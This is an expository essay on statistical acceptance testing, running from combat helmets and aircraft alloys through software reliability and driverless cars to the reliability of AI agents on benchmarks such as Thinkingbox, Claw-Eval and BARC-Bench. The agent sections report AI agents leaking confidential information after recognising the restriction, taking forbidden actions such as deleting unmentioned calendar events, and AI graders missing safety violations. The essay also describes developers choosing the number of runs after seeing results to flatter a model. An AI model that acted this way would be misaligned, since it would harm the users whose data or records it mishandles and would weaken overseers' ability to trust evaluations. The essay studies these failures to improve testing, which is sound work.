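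The National Academies' *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) shows how a larger test with more permitted failures can weaken the pressure on makers to keep penetration rates low. The Army used to allow no penetrations in 20 shots at helmets, and DOT&E replaced this with a limit of 17 in 240. Helmets with a penetration rate of about 10% have a similar chance of passing either test, but those with a 5% rate pass the old test 36% of the time and the new one about 94%.

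To pass 95% of the time under the old helmet rule, a maker needed a penetration rate below about 0.26%. The new rule allows about 4.9%. The longer test gives a far more precise estimate and is fairer to makers, but with its pass mark, a maker no longer benefits from being much better than the requirement. If the department wants helmets that stop 99% of bullets, it has to write that into the requirement.

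### Tolerance limits for aircraft metals

To decide how much strength they can count on, aircraft designers use a lower tolerance limit, which is the mean minus *k* standard deviations. MMPDS (2015), a presentation on the metal-properties handbook of the same name, defines two such values. At least 99% of the material should equal or exceed the A-basis value, and at least 90% the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. If the minimum in the metal's specification is lower than the calculated 99% value, that minimum becomes the A-basis value.

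The US aviation rule *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR) requires enough tests to set design values statistically. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the 99% level applies where a single member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose its structural integrity. The 90% level is enough where other members can safely take over the load.

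Suppose the strengths of 100 specimens of an alloy follow a bell curve with an average of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10. The A-basis value is then about 473 megapascals and the B-basis value about 485. With only 10 specimens and the same average and standard deviation, these values would fall to about 460 and 476. A maker with little data or an inconsistent alloy can still sell the metal, but designers have to use more of it.

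Metal strengths usually don't follow a bell curve. MMPDS requires at least 100 specimens to calculate an A-basis value from one of two more flexible curves, and at least 299 if neither fits. With 299 specimens, an engineer can use the lowest result as the limit without assuming any curve. The same number of trials without a failure rules out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

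## Aircraft systems and driverless cars: failure rates too low to test

Engineers can set a strength limit for an aircraft alloy by breaking a few hundred specimens. For the aircraft's flight controls and other systems, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No practical test can demonstrate a rate that low, so regulators accept other evidence. Makers of driverless cars face a milder version of this problem, because fatal crashes are rare per mile but a large fleet covers many miles.

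### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide to approving aircraft systems, describes how the British aviation authority arrived at it. In the 1960s, the authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that a new design should have fewer than one severe accident from these hazards per ten million flight hours.

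Checking this directly would have meant adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The 100 was a round guess, and an older European guide, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the number is "assumed, arbitrarily". The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation and reports that the European regulator EASA plans to apply the figure to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi had only 20 such failures, the limit would hold the total rate to one accident in 50 million hours, five times better than the British target. With 500, the total rate could be five times worse than the target.

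The limit applies separately to each catastrophic "failure condition", a failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Less severe conditions may occur more often, up to about once in ten million hours for those classed as hazardous and about once in 100,000 hours for those classed as major. The limit covers systems, while other rules cover the airframe's strength and hazards such as debris from a burst engine. The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher than the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion.

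In a large fleet, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour adds up. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 9% chance of occurring in that time, and 100 such conditions would together cause about nine accidents. Yet the FAA aims for no catastrophic failure condition to occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. It explains that these probability limits are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because aircraft, with the help of cautious design, have been acceptably safe in service.

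### Approval by analysis

The main design rule is that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A catastrophe then requires a combination of failures, and engineers can calculate its probability from those of the parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault in a backup is present at most one-thousandth of the time, and the remaining part fails once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives at most one catastrophe in a billion hours. Engineers can measure each factor from tests or service records, although the combined rate is too low to measure that way.

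Multiplying the two failure probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or a maintenance error, the rate of double failures is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes. It also doesn't accept the calculation on its own if experience shows that the failure can happen.

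Software doesn't fit this method well because it doesn't wear out. A second copy of a program also provides no backup, since it contains the same faults and fails on the same input. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can list all the states a system can be in. It accepts "development assurance" instead, and refers makers to the industry standard DO-178 for software. Engineers have to show that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them, with stricter checks when a malfunction could do more harm. This process provides evidence of how carefully a team worked, but not a failure rate, so engineers doing the one-in-a-billion calculation assume that the process has dealt with software faults.

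### Three billion hours

The case against testing for such rates dates from 1993, when two pairs of researchers published it independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began with the amount of testing required. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence requires about three billion failure-free hours. One test rig running day and night would need 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

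Butler and Finelli also rejected two apparent shortcuts. One is to use a reliability-growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers remove faults. They found that such models still need too much testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult part of the problem, so their versions may fail together more often than that. Checking that double failures are as rare as predicted would require billions of hours of testing, about as long as the test this shortcut was meant to replace.

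Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, considered how much confidence a failure-free test can justify. Suppose we know only that a system has run for *t* hours without a failure. Under a standard way of expressing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *u* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *u*). After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 1%. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a 10,000-hour test must have been almost as confident before it.

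Neither argument shows that all software reliability is unmeasurable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, contends that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that makers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because the difficulty of testing depends heavily on the failure rate, and a rate of one in 1,000 uses is easy enough to test for.

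### When the acceptance test itself fails

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe such a case, in which a program had to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Because the reactor also had a simpler backup system, the program was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands (situations that require a shutdown). The utility offered to show this with 99% confidence by using simulated demands. The regulator would license the reactor on other grounds.

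The test cases had to resemble real demands. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as drawing test cases at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. A tester who tries only the strangest cases may find more faults but can't estimate from them how often the program will fail.

Littlewood and Wright calculate that, to pass, the program must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. Even a program ten times better than required, with one failure in 10,000 demands, passes only 63% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a program needs a failure rate of about one in 90,000.

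If the program fails on the 1,000th demand, programmers repair it, because nobody would license it with a known fault, and the test resumes. Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, recommend starting again from zero because the repaired version is a different product. The reactor's regulator also leaned towards starting again, which it considered cautious because the 999 demands the program handled correctly no longer count.

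Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure. An early failure is evidence that the program is poor, perhaps because the task is difficult or the team isn't very good, and the repair removes only one fault. Faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures, so removing one may hardly improve the program. Littlewood and Wright therefore assume that the repair makes no difference, and keep counting both the failure and all earlier demands. With one failure, the program needs 6,635 demands in total to support the same claim. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it must complete another 5,635 without failing. A second failure raises the total to 8,402.

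Under this rule, a program that fails on the last of its 4,602 demands needs only 2,033 more, fewer than if it had started again. Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule, which requires a high probability that the program will get through a stated number of future demands. They set it so that the initial test is again 4,602 demands, and a program that passes has a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46. One failure raises the total number of demands required to 9,229.

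| Demand on which the program fails | Clean demands needed after a restart | Keeping the count, to bound the failure rate | Keeping the count, to predict the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602nd | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the prediction rule, a failure always makes the next test longer than the first. This is because a 99% bound leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate is higher, and doesn't limit how much higher. A prediction has to account for that possibility, and a failure makes it more likely.

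The rules also differ in how often they pass a bad program. Suppose a program has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, and its makers get one attempt at a repair, which changes nothing. The program passes on one of its two attempts 2.0% of the time if the count restarts, 1.6% under the first of Littlewood and Wright's rules and 1.05% under the second. With ten attempts and a restart after each failure, it would pass nearly 10% of the time, for the same reason that a laboratory can get a bad batch of tablets approved by retesting it.

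Tal and colleagues also let a version pass despite some failures. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence, they accept 2,995 tests with no failures, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two. Each of these rules is sound if the tester chooses it beforehand. But a tester who goes on to the next rule when the software fails the first gives it three chances to pass, and software exactly at the limit then passes about 9% of the time. They give this risk as 5%, although such software passed 11% of the time in their own simulation.

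A bad repair remains a problem under all of these rules. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a repair can introduce a new and worse fault, and that their model doesn't allow for this. So although their longer tests are more cautious than a restart in most cases, they don't cover the worst case.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

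That would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If their true rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they were better would need about 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 500 years. The conclusion at the time was that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving before putting the cars on sale.

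Commercial services have since made the mileage easier to collect, though the public shares the risk while the evidence accumulates. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published a comparison with human drivers in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would have been weak evidence about the death rate. The researchers therefore compared more frequent events. Crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury were each significantly less frequent than among human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 99%.

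An interval is that narrow only when human drivers would have had many crashes. If they would have had 20 crashes of some type and the driverless cars had four, the reduction is 80%, but the interval runs from 49% to 95%. The interval for deaths would be far wider.

Waymo's figures are good evidence about injury crashes, although they come from the company itself and depend on a fair estimate of crashes by human drivers, many of which go unreported. Extending the figures to deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents minor crashes also prevents fatal ones. A car might brake better than any human in city traffic and still fail to recognise a rare hazard at high speed. The cars' software also changes as the miles accumulate. Miles driven by an older version are evidence of the current version's safety only if the update did no harm. Littlewood and Wright left the same question open about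 repairs.

Regulators also can't wait for cars to accumulate enough test miles. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision, requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Authorities check this using the manufacturer's safety analysis, track tests and road tests. This is closer to aviation's approach than to RAND's calculation.

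### Ways to need fewer trials

Evidence from before the test can replace some of the trials. In Littlewood and Wright's model, this evidence sets the starting belief about the failure rate. If experience with an earlier reactor program counts as 3,000 demands without a failure, the new program needs 1,602 more instead of 4,602. This assumes that the old program's record applies to the new one. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the earlier evidence would have to supply almost all of the three billion hours needed, because a 10,000-hour test would add very little.

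Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials. The reactor's utility and regulator agreed that its simulator produced realistic demands and that they could tell whether the program had handled each one correctly. Both claims are plausible for a reactor shutdown but much harder to establish for a city street. Suppose one real situation in 1,000 is of a kind that a simulator leaves out, and a car fails in half of those situations. Its failure rate is then at least one in 2,000, even if it passes a billion simulated runs.

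Testing by operating condition is a way to check whether the trials match real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes it for AI systems that detect obstacles in front of trains. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Wiesbrock divides it into classes by factors such as track, weather and signals, estimates how often each class occurs, and draws test cases in those proportions.

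He explains the need for this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. For the mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs to match that mix. Weighting also lets a maker reuse old test results from a different mix of conditions, although the confidence level has to be recalculated.

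The method depends on the estimated frequencies. If a car fails once in 1,000 miles in snow at night, and such miles make up 0.1% of driving, they contribute one failure per million miles. If they actually make up 1%, they contribute ten failures per million miles. Wiesbrock also assumes that the failure rate is constant within each class, but concedes that nobody can realistically define classes narrow enough for that to be true. He argues that a rough model is still better than none, which his earlier experiments support.

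An average over all conditions can also hide a dangerous one. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in ten billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the limit even though it misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group. This removes much of the reduction in testing, because each group then needs about 300 million trials without a miss.

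The largest savings come from proving part of the program correct. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine proof with random testing. One of their examples is a simple safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57% of uses. A program called a solver proves that all smaller inputs are safe, and the tester samples only the rest. For a limit of one failure in a billion at 95% confidence, the number of clean runs falls in proportion to the share of uses left unproved:

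| Share of uses that the proof doesn't cover | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

Almost any program can be tested with three thousand runs. But Ray and Thakkar point out that their calculation assumes exact knowledge of how often each input occurs. If the unproved inputs are ten times as common as the engineers believed, the bound on the failure rate is ten times too low. The proof must also describe the program as it actually runs, including how the computer handles very large numbers.

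So far, the method works on small programs. Ray and Thakkar began with 601 programs from a public benchmark and could evaluate 126. Of the others, 158 used features their tool doesn't support, such as floating-point numbers, and 147 took too long. Of the 126, the tool found the exact failure rate for 59, and plain random testing gave the tighter result for 62. A driverless car recognises pedestrians with a neural network, which consists largely of the kind of calculation the tool doesn't support. The method therefore can't yet reach the table's last two rows for the part of the car most likely to make a rare fatal mistake.

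## AI agents: succeeding once against succeeding every time

AI agents carry out tasks with tools such as a hotel's booking system. They fail far more often than aircraft systems, so a tester can learn a lot about their failures from 20 runs of a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but by the published estimate it would complete only 18% of them in all 20 runs.

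### Why two runs of one task differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent handling a refund may therefore search for the order by the customer's name in one run and by the order number in the next. If the search by name finds two orders and the agent picks the wrong one, it carries out the rest of the refund on the wrong order.

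A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 161 office tasks, three times each, with the temperature at 0 where the model allowed it. Depending on the model, 10 to 31% of the tasks had mixed results. Rounding is one likely cause. A server handling many requests at once may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded total and therefore which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The average score varied little between rounds, with a typical standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, because new failures roughly cancelled out new successes.

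The test itself also varies. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues' benchmark, a second language model plays the customer or employee who needs help. Its wording changes from run to run, and some of its replies contain made-up information. AI judges flagged 6% of its replies as unsupported or contradictory, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Runs that end in a technical error also count as failures, and 63 of 9,157 audited conversations ended that way. If such errors occurred at random, a flawless agent would pass all 20 runs of a task only 87% of the time. Under an all-must-pass rule, errors like these lower the agent's score, just as variation in the clay can make an armour plate fail.

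### At least once or every time

A benchmark's pass@k (at least one of *k* runs succeeds) and pass^k (all *k* succeed) are averages over its tasks.

The usual way of estimating pass@k comes from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code. Code suits an at-least-one rule because a programmer can run automatic tests on ten versions of a program and keep one that works. A company can't try ten refunds and keep a correct one, since a wrong one may already have gone out. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace pass^k to τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline and have to follow the company's rules.

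Writers on AI agents often contrast "97%" with "34%". For an agent with a 70% success rate, these are the chances of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3, 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973) and of succeeding in all three (pass^3, 0.7³ = 0.343). Both figures are calculated from the 70% rate, though at least one paper presents them as a measurement. The calculation assumes that the agent has the same success rate on every task. If it always completes 70% of its tasks and never completes the other 30%, both figures are 70%.

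### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

A tester doesn't know a task's true success rate, only that *c* of *n* runs succeeded. There are two common ways to estimate pass^k from these numbers. One is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The other, called the plug-in estimate, treats the observed success rate as the true one:

(*c*/*n*)^*k*.

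The two estimates can differ widely. Suppose eight of ten runs succeed and *k* is 8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the first formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

The first estimate is unbiased, meaning that if a tester repeated the ten-run test many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass^k. The table shows this for a task with a true success rate of 80%, and therefore a true pass^8 of 16.8%.

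| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The plug-in estimate is too high on average because a lucky result raises the eighth power by more than an unlucky one lowers it. The unbiased estimate is right on average but unstable. It jumps from 20% with nine successes to 100% with ten, and no possible result gives exactly 16.8%. When *k* equals *n*, the unbiased estimate is 100% if every run succeeds and 0% otherwise. The two estimates are closer when *n* is much larger than *k*. For *k* = 3, eight successes in ten give an unbiased estimate of 46.7% and a plug-in estimate of 51.2%.

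*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs and concludes that the chance of eight users in a row having a good experience is only 2.2%. Ten runs are too few to support such a precise figure, and if the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 16.8%.

In their own experiment, a customer-support agent checked whether a refund was possible, 16 times for each of several simulated personalities. Success rates ranged from 88% to 94%, and pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. These figures correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs, so a single extra success more than doubled the estimate of pass^8. With 14 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 62% to 98%, which puts pass^8 between 2% and 88%.

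### What 20 runs per task revealed

Thinkingbox's tasks come from five fictional businesses, including a shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. In a typical task, a guest wants to change a booking, and the agent has to follow company policy, ask for missing details and update the right records. A program then compares the company's databases with the correct final state. The run fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain requirements.

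The table gives the results that Li and colleagues report for five of the models. The last three columns count tasks.

| Model | Average success | pass@20 | pass^20 | Never passed | Mixed results | Passed 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
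| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of the 18 models. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on average success but second on pass^20. Its fifth place is uncertain because its confidence interval overlaps those of the models ranked next to it, but its lead over third-placed GPT-5.4 on pass^20 is well outside the margin of error.

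Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate for pass^20. With 20 runs and *k* = 20, the unbiased estimate counts only tasks that a model passes in every run, so it can't distinguish between a model that passes 19 runs of a task and one that passes none. The plug-in estimate is reasonable for ranking models, but it makes them look more reliable. Kimi-K3 has a pass^20 of 17.6%, although it passed only 68 of 507 tasks (13.4%) in all 20 runs. Grok-4.3 has a pass^20 of 0.72%, although it didn't pass any task in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's figure equals its share of tasks with a perfect record (241 of 507), so it seems to come from the unbiased formula. Claude Opus 5 has a perfect record on ten more tasks than Astra.

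An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task may still fail on later runs. At 95% confidence, the result only rules out success rates below 86% on that task.

### Failures that cluster in particular tasks

Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks in all 20 trials. If its success rate on every task had equaled its average of 58.31%, its pass^20 would have been 0.5831^20, or about 0.002%, and it would probably not have passed any task all 20 times. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3 has almost the same average, but its failures are spread over many more tasks.

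This clustering makes the runs dependent on each other, like concrete cylinders from the same batch. The standard errors published for Thinkingbox are enough to work out how strong the dependence is. If Astra passes one run of a randomly chosen task, it has about a 94% chance of passing the next run of that task. If it fails, the chance is about 9%. For Kimi-K3, the figures are about 77% and 30%. If a model's success rate were the same on every task, the result of one run wouldn't help to predict the next.

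An agent can fail a task repeatedly because it makes the same mistake each time. In one task by Ye and colleagues, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people called Zhang. The agent should ask which one is meant. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking, and they would probably have made the same mistake in further runs.

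Two agents with the same average can therefore have opposite results:

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always completes half of the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B completes every task in half of its runs | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A company can find out which tasks agent A can't do by running each task once, and leave those to its employees. No task is safe to hand over to agent B. But agent B has shown that it can do every task, so it is the more promising candidate for further training.

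Milletarì and Kundu report that after Qwen3.8-27B received further training that rewarded it for passing Thinkingbox's checks, its average success on the benchmark rose from 52% to 61%. Its pass^k also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed, so the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. The success rate went up on 291 tasks and down on 126, though some of these changes were probably due to chance.

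### More runs or more tasks

To separate differences between tasks from differences between runs, Milletarì and Kundu use a hierarchical model. Each task has its own true success rate *s*, and these rates vary from task to task with variance *B*. Repeated runs of one task vary with variance *s*(1 − *s*), and *W* is the average of this over all tasks. If a tester runs *M* tasks *n* times each, the variance of the overall average is

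*B*/*M* + *W*/(*Mn*).

Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding tasks also reduces the error from variation between tasks. In an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the average is 7.3 percentage points. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would calculate 2.5 points and might report a difference between two agents that was only noise.

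For Astra, *B* makes up about 85% of the variance of a single result, and running each task 20 times instead of once reduced the standard error of Astra's average score only from about 2.2 points to 2.0. For Kimi-K3, where *B* is a little under half, the extra runs reduced it from 2.2 to 1.6. A tester who only wants to know the average is therefore usually better off adding tasks than repeating them. But estimating pass^k requires repeated runs of the same task, because a single run can't distinguish agent A from agent B.

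The first part of the formula matters only for conclusions about other tasks of the same kind. For these 507 tasks alone, enough runs can make the estimate of an agent's performance as precise as needed. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and more runs can't correct for tasks that are unlike the agent's real work.

### One violation in five attempts

Thinkingbox mostly measures whether agents complete their tasks. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applied an all-must-pass rule to safety. The benchmark has 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee named Quinn, whose poor scores have led to a formal improvement plan. The whole company can read the calendar, so an agent that puts the reason for the meeting in the invitation reveals it to all of Quinn's colleagues. Each model tried every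 task five times, and a task counted as safe only if none of the five attempts included a violation.

GPT-6 Astra was safe every time on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. If one safe attempt had been enough, Gemini would have scored 46.4% and DeepSeek 51.8%, reversing their order. Of the 110 tasks, Gemini was safe every time on 26, unsafe every time on 59 and inconsistent on 25. DeepSeek was safe every time on only 10 and inconsistent on 47.

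Li and colleagues argue that one violation should fail a task because the harm can be hard or impossible to undo. An 80% success rate may be good for an agent that writes reports, but it is too low for one that must keep secrets. This is a good argument, and stronger than the one for requiring 20 correct bookings, because a hotel can usually fix a wrong booking.

A task with one violation in five attempts counts the same as a task with five, so their score does not measure the share of attempts that cause harm, as they point out. Astra failed 30 of the 110 tasks, so the share of its attempts with a violation could be anything from 5.5% (one per failed task) to 27.3% (five per failed task). The share in ordinary office work is probably lower, because the team selected tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. An agent can also score well without being useful. Stopping to ask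 the user for a decision counts as safe, so an agent that did nothing else would score 100%.

Errors in judging also add up over five attempts. The judge was a language model, and in a sample of 300 attempts it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts at random, an agent that never broke a rule would be scored as safe on only 77% of the tasks. Missed violations would make an agent look safer than it is.

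When the request itself didn't conflict with a rule, Astra was safe every time on 96% of file-handling tasks but only 66% of communication tasks. In half of the tasks it failed, it had found the relevant restriction and violated it anyway.

### The limit on each run

Claw-Eval scores each run from 0 to 1 for how well the agent completed the task and recovered from errors. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75. A task counts towards Pass^3 if the lowest of its three scores reaches this limit, and towards Pass@3 if the highest does. These are the worst-result and best-result rules from materials and brake testing, and here too the results depend on where the limit is set.

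Ye and colleagues recalculated the Pass^3 ranking with other limits and compared it with the original using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Limit on each run | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

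The 14 models form 91 pairs, and a correlation of 0.74 means that roughly 12 of those pairs change order. Small changes to the limit make little difference, but a customer who needs nearly perfect work should not rely on a ranking made at 0.75. An agent that scores 0.78 in every run passes all its tasks at a limit of 0.75 and none at 0.80. A rival that scores 0.95 in every run of half its tasks and 0.50 in every run of the rest passes half of them at either limit, so it ranks below the first agent at 0.75 and above it at 0.80.

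Ranking models by their worst result instead of their average can also change which one comes first. On the 199 tasks that all 14 models attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average score (81.4%, against 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus leads on Pass^3 (70.4%, against 67.8% for Sonnet). The Pass^3 gap is about five tasks.

A forbidden action, such as deleting a calendar event that the user didn't mention, sets the score for that run to zero. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0 average 0.63, so two good runs and one violation can get the same average as three mediocre runs. Under the worst-result rule, the task fails because one run scored zero.

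Ye and colleagues also made tools fail at random, which adds variation between runs without changing the tasks. As the failure rate of tool calls rose from 0 to 60%, the share of tasks that agents finished in at least one of three runs (Pass@3) stayed almost level, while the share they finished in all three (Pass^3) fell by up to 24 percentage points. A test in which tools never fail can therefore overstate how consistent an agent will be in real use.

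### When every run has to succeed

An all-must-pass rule is best justified for a recurring task that nobody checks. An agent that runs a company's payroll every month has to succeed 12 times a year, so pass^12 is a sensible measure. The agent needs a success rate of 99.1% per run to have a 90% chance of a year without a failure.

Pass^k can mislead when the tasks differ, because it measures repeats of one task and 20 customers usually bring 20 different problems. Astra's pass^20 of 47% applies to a customer who brings the same problem 20 times. If 20 customers bring tasks selected at random from Thinkingbox, the chance that Astra helps all of them is its average success rate to the power of 20, or 0.002%. For a business that serves many customers, the average success rate and a list of the tasks that fail are more useful than pass^k.

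An at-least-one rule is reasonable if failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise a success. Recognising success can be hard. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs in Thinkingbox ended normally after the agent had changed some records, so a user might see no reason to try again. A second AI model may also miss problems. In Claw-Eval, a language model that read the full conversations and the grading rules missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the complete grading system found. An at-least-one rule also suits tests of what a system can do at all, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and tests of what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly.

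The choice of *k* can decide which agent wins. Suppose one agent has a 90% success rate on every task, and another always completes 60% of the tasks and never the rest:

| *k* | pass^k of the agent with 90% on every task | pass^k of the agent that always completes 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 60% |

Similarly, in Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 leads Astra by 7 percentage points on a single run but trails it by 16 over 20 runs. A developer that chooses *k*, the number of runs, after seeing the results can pick the value that suits its model, much as a laboratory can stop retesting once a batch passes. The tester should set *k* before the test, based on how often the task will recur in use.

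Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting average success, pass@k and pass^k together, with their uncertainty and enough detail on individual tasks to show where an agent got worse. If a tester publishes the number of successes for every task, readers can calculate pass^k for whatever *k* suits their use, up to the number of runs.

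## Tests for harmful AI outputs: what zero failures shows

Developers also test whether a model gives harmful answers. Usually, a tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, called prompts, and a grader, often another language model, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The developer's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, gives the share of harmful answers, which is now often zero.

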